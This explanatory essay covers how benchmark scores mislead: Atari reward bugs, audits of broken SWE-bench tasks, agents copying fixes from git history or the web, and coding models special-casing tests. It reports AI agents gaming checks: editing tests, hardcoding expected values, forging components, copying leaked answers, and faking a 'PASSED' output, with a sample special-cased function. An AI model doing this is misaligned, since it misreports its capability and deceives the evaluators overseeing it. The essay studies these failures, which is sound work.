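CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

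The error was using the game's score as the reward, which OpenAI had "assumed" would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The game itself didn't malfunction. This is a borderline case of a missed flaw, because the agent's behaviour revealed a mismatch that the researchers hadn't expected, but they could have found it by reading the scoring rules and asking whether a boat could benefit from staying in one place.

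Yet a year and a half later, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) described the game score as "what we care about". By that standard, the boat in the lagoon and the agent on the blinking platforms both succeeded. Researchers have differed on how to treat points earned through bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the Q\*bert bug among their paper's contributions and kept the points. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes an agent that scored up to 804,900 through an unreported bug, but excludes those playthroughs from its average. *Go-Explore* discards routes that use the treasure room, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* blocks the skull-platform trick during the search. Machado and colleagues warned that score does not necessarily indicate progress in AI, since an agent can get stuck collecting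 small rewards, but they kept using it because other researchers did.

Whether points from a bug should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. The Q\*bert result supports the claim that an algorithm is good at finding whatever earns reward, but points from a bug are not evidence that an agent plays well or better than a person. Since the Arcade Learning Environment is meant to measure general competence, it is right to leave out the affected games. Researchers can do this only for bugs they have noticed, however, and a bug that adds a tenth to an ordinary score is easier to miss than one that produces a score of 800,000, so its points may stay in the average.

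### Good scores for the wrong reasons

An agent can also win by ordinary play without having learned what the game seems to require. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested for such shortcuts by altering the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still once it has returned the ball. The team tried ten kinds of agent on about 30 variants of 17 games, most of them simpler than the originals, and all ten did markedly worse on the variants. In a separate study of 15 games, 128 people adapted far better after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. The agents had trained with sticky actions, so this remedy does not prevent such shortcuts.

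The *JAXtari* team has since rewritten more than 45 Atari games from scratch. Agents found the same shortcuts in the new and original versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, which suggests the shortcuts come from the design of the games and not from the emulator. To check the new versions, the team had language models compare the code with the original manuals, and human experts played the old and new versions side by side. The team then trained agents on each game and looked for unintended shortcuts in the learning curves.

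## SWE-bench: four rounds of review and the broken tasks each one left

SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real software projects, is a better test of deliberate human review than the Atari games, where people found most of the bugs because a score looked odd or because they happened to watch an agent play. Between August 2024 and October 2026, companies hired professional software engineers for four large reviews of SWE-bench tasks and published counts of what they found. Each of the first three reviews left many broken tasks that later reviewers found.

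### How a bug report becomes a task

Users of an open-source project report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue on GitHub, a website that hosts code. Someone who wants to resolve the issue submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that the change works. If the project's maintainers are satisfied, they merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark in three steps:

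1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests with and without the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test failed without it and passed with it. They also dropped any that caused installation or runtime errors.

This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the human fix, and must write a patch. The grader then runs two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and show whether the agent has broken anything else. A patch must pass all of them. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60 per cent of tasks have only one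 fail-to-pass test.

People wrote the issue, the fix and the tests for every task, but a program chose the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues considered it an advantage that they could add new ones with "minimal human intervention". The third selection step amounts to running the reference solution, which checks only that one fix, although they wanted agents to be free to find others. Contributors write tests to confirm their own fixes and have no reason to make them fair to someone who solves the problem another way.

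The tests were rejecting correct work, but at first this hardly affected the results. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved only 1.96 per cent of the tasks, too few for anyone to notice the problem from the scores.

### August 2024: three developers for every task

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, but found tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" argument and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning with one exact wording, including the version in which support for the argument will end. The developers chose that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent can't see.

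OpenAI recruited 93 developers with experience in Python. Each had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. The developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people working separately on each. They rated how underspecified the issue was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, both on a scale from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer on either question was enough to remove the task as unfit for use.

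The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. With other faults included, the screening removed 68.3 per cent. About 540 tasks survived, and OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many of the hardest as it could. These make up SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released with the creators of SWE-bench. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16 per cent on the old set to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Some of that rise may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed.

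OpenAI knew that this rule would also discard good tasks, and accepted the loss to be more confident in the rest. But the review focused mainly on tests that rejected good work. The developers had to rate this problem on a scale, but could report tests that accepted bad work only in a free-text field for other major problems.

For the next year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted scores on Verified when they released models. Outside analysts mostly trusted the review. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) gave two reasons to think errors were rare: maintainers had merged every fix, and three annotators had checked every task. The merges are weaker evidence than they seem, because the maintainers were not deciding whether a fix's tests should be used to grade other people's fixes.

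Brand and Denain also found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35 per cent) invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be about 6 per cent. If that share also held for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the error rate would be 10 per cent. They gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent, and said they had judged strictly to get an upper bound.

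### February 2026: the tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks had material flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one implementation. In 18.8 per cent they were too wide, checking for functions that the task description never mentioned. A further 5.1 per cent had other problems.

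Pylint-4551 is a task with narrow tests. Pylint checks Python code for errors and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The agent's task is to make the diagrams show the types declared in the code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue the agent is given. If a patch has no function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the grader rejects the patch without checking any diagrams.

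The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task describes. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when a is divisible by p. For example, 289 is 17 × 17, so x = 0 is a solution when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, but the function doesn't return it. An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case. However, the original pull request resolved this issue and two others, and also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, so agents often fix the one described correctly and still fail.

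The percentages correspond to 82 flawed tasks out of 138: 49 with narrow tests, 26 with wide ones and 7 with other problems. That is at least 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Those tasks are possible, because o3 solved them reliably, but they could still be flawed. An agent can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires, and some of the tests may be too weak to reject many wrong solutions.

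The gap between 16.4 per cent and Epoch AI's 5 to 10 per cent comes mostly from how often reviewers found flaws in the tasks they checked. If Brand and Denain's rate of 35 per cent held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 of them would be flawed, or 9.6 per cent of the benchmark, which is at the top of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI had more people look at each task, which probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed" but still gives the older estimate.

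The narrow and wide tests both cause false rejections, which lower scores. The 59.4 per cent figure does not measure wrong fixes that pass, although some secondary accounts, such as Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, take it to mean that "wrong fixes pass" as well as that correct ones fail. If the 82 tasks are impossible for an agent that knows only what the task provides, such an agent can score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already close to that.

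A later check of the whole benchmark suggests that the true number is higher than 82. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests, and flagged a task only if both judged that some would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89 per cent of the over-strict ones and 4 per cent of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23 per cent. In one of these, a date-selection form in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the form not crash, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly the string "0-0-0".

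Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61 per cent passed. Some of these may have been wrong, because looser tests can also accept bad patches. When the model loosened the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. The gap between the two pass rates is large enough to suggest that many of the rejected patches were good.

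### How nearly impossible tasks exposed memorised answers

OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning mentioned that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and OpenAI said the reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes. An engineer with only the issue and the old code would probably not have chosen that name, so tests like this one inadvertently identify agents that already know the answer.

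Release notes are public, so this example doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had seen the fix itself. OpenAI looked for stronger evidence by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in Verified for up to 15 turns each. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording in some cases. Claude quoted a comment from the old code word for word. Gemini received only a task's identifier and supplied details of the issue and the exact change that resolved it. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

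The 31 tasks are 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over the previous six months. Memorised answers could therefore account for the rise, though this doesn't show that they did. False rejections also did not lower every model's score equally, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass tests that rejected another model's equally good solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

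### Wrong fixes that passed

OpenAI had chosen its 138 tasks because an agent kept failing them, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already looked for such tests. The researchers used a language model to write extra tests for each task, then ran them on the human fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

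One of their examples comes from the plotting library seaborn, where an issue asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. In the original test, every row with missing data lacks both its x and y values. One agent's patch discarded missing x values and missing y values separately, then raised an error if the two remaining lists differed in length. The patch passed because the lengths always match in that test, but it fails when a row lacks only its x value.

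Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them, or 15.7 per cent, were wrong. The grading software, which read test results from a log, also often got a test's name wrong when the entry ran over two lines. Correcting this changed the records of 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Allowing for overlap, the team found 169 wrong patches that had passed in Verified and another 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

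The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the Verified leaderboard, though the top scores moved little. Amazon's agent had led with 55 per cent against 54.2 for an agent called devlo, and both dropped to 53.6. These counts are a minimum, because the method works only on tasks that some agent has already passed. As Yu and colleagues stress, 93 developers had overlooked the 26 tasks, but nobody had asked them to rate this problem.

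In March 2026 METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI agents, tested whether maintainers of SWE-bench projects would accept AI agents' patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, although the projects had once merged all of them. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

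The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions, but a patch like that can still do the task. Other patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and only these were false passes. The study therefore supports Yu and colleagues' finding that false passes exist, but its headline figure of about half is not an estimate of how common they are.

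METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit, which this seems to contradict, deserves more weight on this point because its engineers examined the tests themselves on many more tasks. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. The maintainers were also deciding whether they would merge a patch, a higher standard than correctness, and a patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway.

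### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended in February and rejected in July

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark from Scale AI in place of Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. It describes all the tasks as "human-verified", with enough added context to make them solvable. Scale AI had experts rewrite vague issues, according to its research site, Scale Labs, whereas OpenAI had discarded such issues in 2024. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, so an agent should not have to guess a function's name, as it did in pylint-4551.

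In February, OpenAI said SWE-Bench Pro was "not perfect" but recommended it because models seemed to have memorised much less of it. OpenAI did not mention an audit of the tests. Over eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited those tasks and withdrew its recommendation on July 8 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

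OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and agents' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. OpenAI classed 200 tasks as broken this way, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30 per cent.

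The reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 per cent (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any flagged task. OpenAI concluded that the agent-assisted review had been conservative, but the engineers may also have been too ready to find fault, since they saw only suspicious tasks. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Aggarwal and Hu's method, which looks only for over-strict tests, flags 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35 per cent.

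Both reviews found tests that enforced unstated details, as in Verified, and misleading instructions that contradicted the tests or pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI blamed the source of the tasks, since people write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over long discussions, and not to set self-contained problems. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, which would allow "better human oversight". This comes close to assuming that human design brings careful inspection. SWE-bench does show that tests written for another purpose make poor graders. But Scale AI's experts had written the requirements in SWE-Bench Pro specifically to test models, and many tasks were still broken.

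### October 2026: 480 tasks repaired or retired

Scale AI then repaired the benchmark with Reflection, which had vetted its own training tasks unusually thoroughly. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

An automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two further audits of the revised set then flagged 200 tasks. In one, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution. In the other, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second audit found 39 problem tasks that the first had missed. Twenty-three engineers spent a reported 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task. They rejected some flags and left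 43 of the tasks unchanged. A final review then changed another 340 tasks.

The table counts each task once, under the defect that its main change addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or only incidental details | 1 | 33 |
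| Fault in the grading setup or the sandbox | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Not all of the 480 changed tasks should count as broken. Most of the 228 repairs to grading setups changed technical files, for instance to run only the relevant tests instead of a whole project's. Excluding the grading-setup repairs and the miscellaneous category leaves 212 tasks, or 29 per cent, close to OpenAI's estimate. But some of the grading faults did lower agents' scores. The old grader could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited certain files that the tests also changed, and 44 correct or possibly correct attempts by two models failed for this reason alone.

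Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions and, with one exception, left the hidden tests unchanged. Each instruction had to cover every behaviour the tests checked without revealing how the original programmer had implemented it. In one task, from the security vulnerability scanner vuls, the agent must list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test requires its folder name without the ending, such as "Sample" for Sample.app. The original instruction omitted this requirement, and no agent setup had solved the task. After the repair added it, all five systems in a comparison solved the task.

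To check each repair, the team had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a fix from the new instruction. They kept the repair only if this fix passed the hidden tests. Aggarwal and Hu warn that loosening the tests, the alternative to repairing an instruction, can let wrong patches through.

The choice to keep the tests fixed meant that the team could do little about weak ones. A task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, asks for a new cache, a store of recently used data. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so an agent can pass with a cache that never stores or finds anything. The team discarded this task and 32 others with the same type of defect, but that removes only the weak tests that someone noticed. The team also confirmed that an empty patch fails every remaining task, which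 is a minimal safeguard. (Researchers have since attacked the tests of both Verified and V2 deliberately, as a later section describes.)

The old grader also ran in the same sandbox the agent had worked in. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could earn full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", without changing the project's code. When some agents couldn't download a software component, they forged one outside the patch, unprompted, and the grader accepted the result. V2 applies each patch to a fresh copy of the sandbox before grading it, so changes outside the patch no longer count.

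The best system solves 99.4 per cent of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, and at least one other leading system solves each of the four it fails. This is good evidence that the tests now reject few correct solutions, but it does not show whether they still pass incorrect ones. The repair also cannot remove what models have memorised, because the projects published the fixes for these tasks before developers trained the models.

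## Coding tasks that left the answer in the repository's history

An agent that hasn't memorised a published fix can still copy it if it finds it while working. Until September 2025, SWE-bench's sandboxes could contain the fix. The 93 developers who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified rated the issue texts and the tests, but this flaw was in the script that set up the sandbox.

### How a repository keeps later changes

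Most software projects keep their code in Git, a version-control program. Each time a developer saves a set of changes, Git stores a commit, which records the state of every file, a short description and a link to the previous commit. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. A branch moves to the newest commit as developers add work, while a tag, usually a version number, stays on the same one. Git keeps all of this in a hidden folder, and anyone who clones (copies) the project normally gets all of it.

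A SWE-bench task needs the code as it stood just before the human fix. Epoch AI published the script that prepares one of the Django tasks, which works in three steps:

1. It clones the project from GitHub with its full history, up to the day of copying.
2. It resets the project to the last commit before the fix.
3. It removes the link to the original repository on GitHub.

The reset changes the files the agent sees and moves the current branch back, but it deletes no commits, so the sandbox may still contain years of later work. Removing the link also removes the names of GitHub's branches, but the tags remain. If the project released a new version after the fix, that version's tag still leads to the fix. The command `git log --all` lists every commit that can be reached from a remaining branch or tag. Other commits usually stay in the folder until Git clears out unused data, and other commands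 can recover them.

### A warning in July 2025 and a discovery in September

Epoch AI's July 2025 post was mainly about disk space. An engineer trying to shrink the sandbox images for SWE-bench found that Git history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to one Django task. In a side note, the engineer asked whether the images should include the history. The engineer thought agents should see past commits, as a human developer would, but noted that a "sophisticated cheating model" might switch to a later tag or recover commits no longer reachable from any branch or tag. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one. Epoch AI left the history in because it wanted its images to match the official ones.

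Two months later, a researcher at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were already doing this. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on pytest-6202, a task from the testing tool pytest. It found the later fix in the repository's history, noted that the bug was fixed in newer versions, and applied the same change to the old version.

SWE-bench's maintainers called the flaw "a classic bug" in public discussions. They had believed their code was enough to remove later history, but it wasn't. They had also read many rollouts without noticing the problem. They said it seemed to affect only recent models, perhaps because those models had learned reward hacking in training. They released new sandbox images without the later commits and did further clean-up in early 2026.

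One maintainer said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. This estimate came from a quick, preliminary search, and there was no automatic way to check the existing rollouts. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provided better evidence by using a language model to search its own logs of five models, which had each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits, including one that changed tests related to the bug it was fixing, but never at the fix itself. OpenAI's o3 had found newer versions of the code on the internet and used them to solve two tasks. Human reviewers confirmed the successful cases, though the search may have missed others. These results support the maintainers' view that the effect on scores was small, at least for models of that period.

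### IQuest-Coder-V1's corrected score

The effect was larger a few months later. At the start of 2026, a developer called IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models with up to 40 billion parameters. It claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher than the 80.9 per cent scored by Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model. IQuestLab also published its rollouts, and people who read them saw the model looking up later commits.

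According to AiCybr's review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated sandbox images that still contained those commits. IQuestLab reran the benchmark in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2 per cent, which is also the figure in its own *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench had fixed the leak months before the original claim, but old copies still in use did not have the fix.

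The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, reports in its account of a post by researchers at Berkeley that 24.4 per cent of the model's runs had copied the answer from the history. The site is a weak source, but the figure fits the two scores. Suppose that a share c of runs copy the fix and pass, and that the other runs pass at the model's honest rate s. The score is then:

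c + (1 − c)s

If c is 0.244 and s is 0.762, the result is 82.0 per cent, close to the 81.4 per cent that IQuestLab first claimed. The calculation assumes that the model copied as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it did, it could have solved most of the copied tasks anyway, which explains how copying in nearly a quarter of the runs could raise the score by only about five points.

### From the history to the web

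Other benchmarks that use the same kind of task had the same leak. Poolside, which develops coding models, found the leak when the SWE-Bench Pro score of Laguna M.1, a model in training, rose by 20 per cent over a weekend to about 64 per cent (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped.

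The sandbox images contained the projects' later history. On one task, the agent searched all commits for the name of a function, found the one that made the required change and displayed it in full. Someone had reported this leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, but Poolside's images still had it in 2026. Adams and colleagues also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's sandboxes. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in several programming languages, had removed the other branches but kept the tags.

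Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 also exploited the leak in SWE-Bench Pro, as Poolside's model had, according to Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark. Datacurve said they did so in more than 12 per cent of the rollouts it reviewed, ProPakistani reported in *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most of the models Datacurve examined did not exploit the leak.

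After Poolside removed the later history, its agents began looking for the projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for benchmarks of this kind, but the setup and grading software needed GitHub to install components, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. The agents then tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which distribute finished releases of software. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, an agent tried to download a different release of the library and read the relevant file. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues concluded that changing a benchmark could not by itself stop the behaviour while agents had network access, which many tasks require.

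Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A second model read each run, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. In 57 per cent of the runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it had taken the fix from the Git history that came with the sandbox. It could do so because Cursor was using images from before SWE-bench's repair.

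Jain found that 63 per cent of successful runs retrieved the fix, but some of those runs might have succeeded without it. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent, or about 637 tasks, so it retrieved the fix in roughly 400 of its successes. When Cursor closed off the history and most of the internet, the score fell to 73.0 per cent, a loss of about 103 tasks. If those losses all came from tasks where the agent had retrieved the fix, it could solve about three-quarters of such tasks without it.

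For this comparison, Cursor replaced each project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked all network traffic except to approved package registries. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Multilingual under the standard and strict conditions, with each model at its highest listed setting.

| Model | Standard (%) | Strict (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
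| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

Opus improved by 14.8 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8 under standard conditions but by only 6.0 under strict conditions, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to the web or the history. The GPT models show no such increase from one version to the next.

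The difference between the two conditions measures copying only approximately. The strict sandbox also blocks older commits and online documentation, which a developer could properly use, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help. But it leaves the package registries open, so the strict scores may still include some copied fixes. Poolside's agents had tried to use the registries, and CAISI had seen o3 install the latest version of a library to read its source code.

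Jain's results are also hard to reconcile with Datacurve's. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro under strict conditions, which is surprisingly little if it had been copying in more than 12 per cent of its runs. It may have copied mostly on tasks it could solve anyway, or the two companies may have run it differently. Prompts also matter, since Jain found that the agent tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

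Cursor and Poolside both sell coding tools or models, and Jain recommends Cursor's private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, so Cursor has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. However, Cursor was probably not trying only to flatter its products, because it published results in which its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

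An agent can infer that a fix exists even from an ordinary program in the sandbox. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the sandbox was built after the bug was fixed, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

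### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Some programmers who discussed the leak in September 2025 defended the agents, arguing that it is sensible to check whether a newer version or a colleague's branch already contains a fix, and that they would do the same. The company Superconductor reported signs of cheating in 20 of 30 implementations by the model Grok 4.5. In one work log, the agent reasoned that the feature it was supposed to build already existed on the project's main branch, found the commit and applied it. In ordinary work, this would often be right, because writing the feature again would waste time.

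CAISI objects to copied fixes even if nobody told the agent not to look for them. It uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the situation they are trying to imitate. A developer facing a new bug, for example, cannot look up its future fix. If a score is supposed to show how well an agent repairs new bugs, copied fixes make it misleading. Jain accepts that a benchmark could reasonably test how well agents find existing solutions, provided its makers say so.

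Some searches are harder to classify. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, involves path tracing, which renders images by following rays of light. Poolside's agent found a small published program for a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it. Adams and colleagues would not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to solved ones is an important part of engineering. Jain describes a clearer case, in which an agent obtained a task's hidden tests and hardcoded the expected error message. This is test special-casing, which would be wrong even if the benchmark allowed web searches.

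Adams and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity about whether copying was allowed by adding an instruction to SWE-Bench Pro tasks that told agents not to use online solutions or copy from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the instruction reduced the copying but did not end it. Some of the earlier copying may therefore have come from an unclear task. The remaining copying broke a stated rule, but the model may have been poor at following instructions. Adams and colleagues consider the rule useful even when an agent ignores it, because it makes it fair to penalize the agent for copying.

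## Coding models trained in 2025 that wrote code to fit the tests

An agent that can neither remember nor find the published fix may still pass a coding task by writing code that fits the tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that turns whole numbers into Roman numerals, and the agent can read a test file that checks 4, 9 and 40. This function passes:

```
def roman(n):
    if n == 4: return "IV"
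    if n == 9: return "IX"
    if n == 40: return "XL"
```

The code returns nothing for 14 because it contains three stored answers and no rule for building a numeral. This is the most obvious form of test special-casing. In a less obvious form, the code has a general rule that is wrong for some numbers, plus an extra line for each tested number the rule gets wrong.

If the grader runs only those three tests, this function earns the same reward as a correct one. It is also easier to write. If an agent's honest attempts at a task succeed with probability p and its special-cased attempts nearly always pass, special-casing earns about 1/p times as much reward per attempt. The advantage is small on a task that the agent solves honestly nine times in ten, but about tenfold on a task that it solves once in ten, so training reinforces special-casing most on the tasks that the agent finds hardest.

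Hidden tests remove most of this advantage. The three stored answers fail on any new number. Code whose general rule is wrong for a share e of inputs passes k hidden tests on random inputs with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. If the rule is wrong for a tenth of all numbers, the code passes ten such tests 35 per cent of the time and thirty about 4 per cent. But when the tests are hidden, an agent may fail because of a requirement that nobody gave it, as the SWE-bench reviews showed.

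### Special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic found special-casing in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model before releasing it in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report for the release, describes the behaviour in a section headed "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". When the model worked as a coding agent, it occasionally returned the expected test values directly, and sometimes it edited the tests to match its own output. It usually tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging. It turned to special cases mostly after repeated failures, particularly when the tests conflicted or a few unusual inputs would not fit a general solution. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded special-casing mainly on tasks that the model could not otherwise solve. The model often labelled the special case in a code comment.

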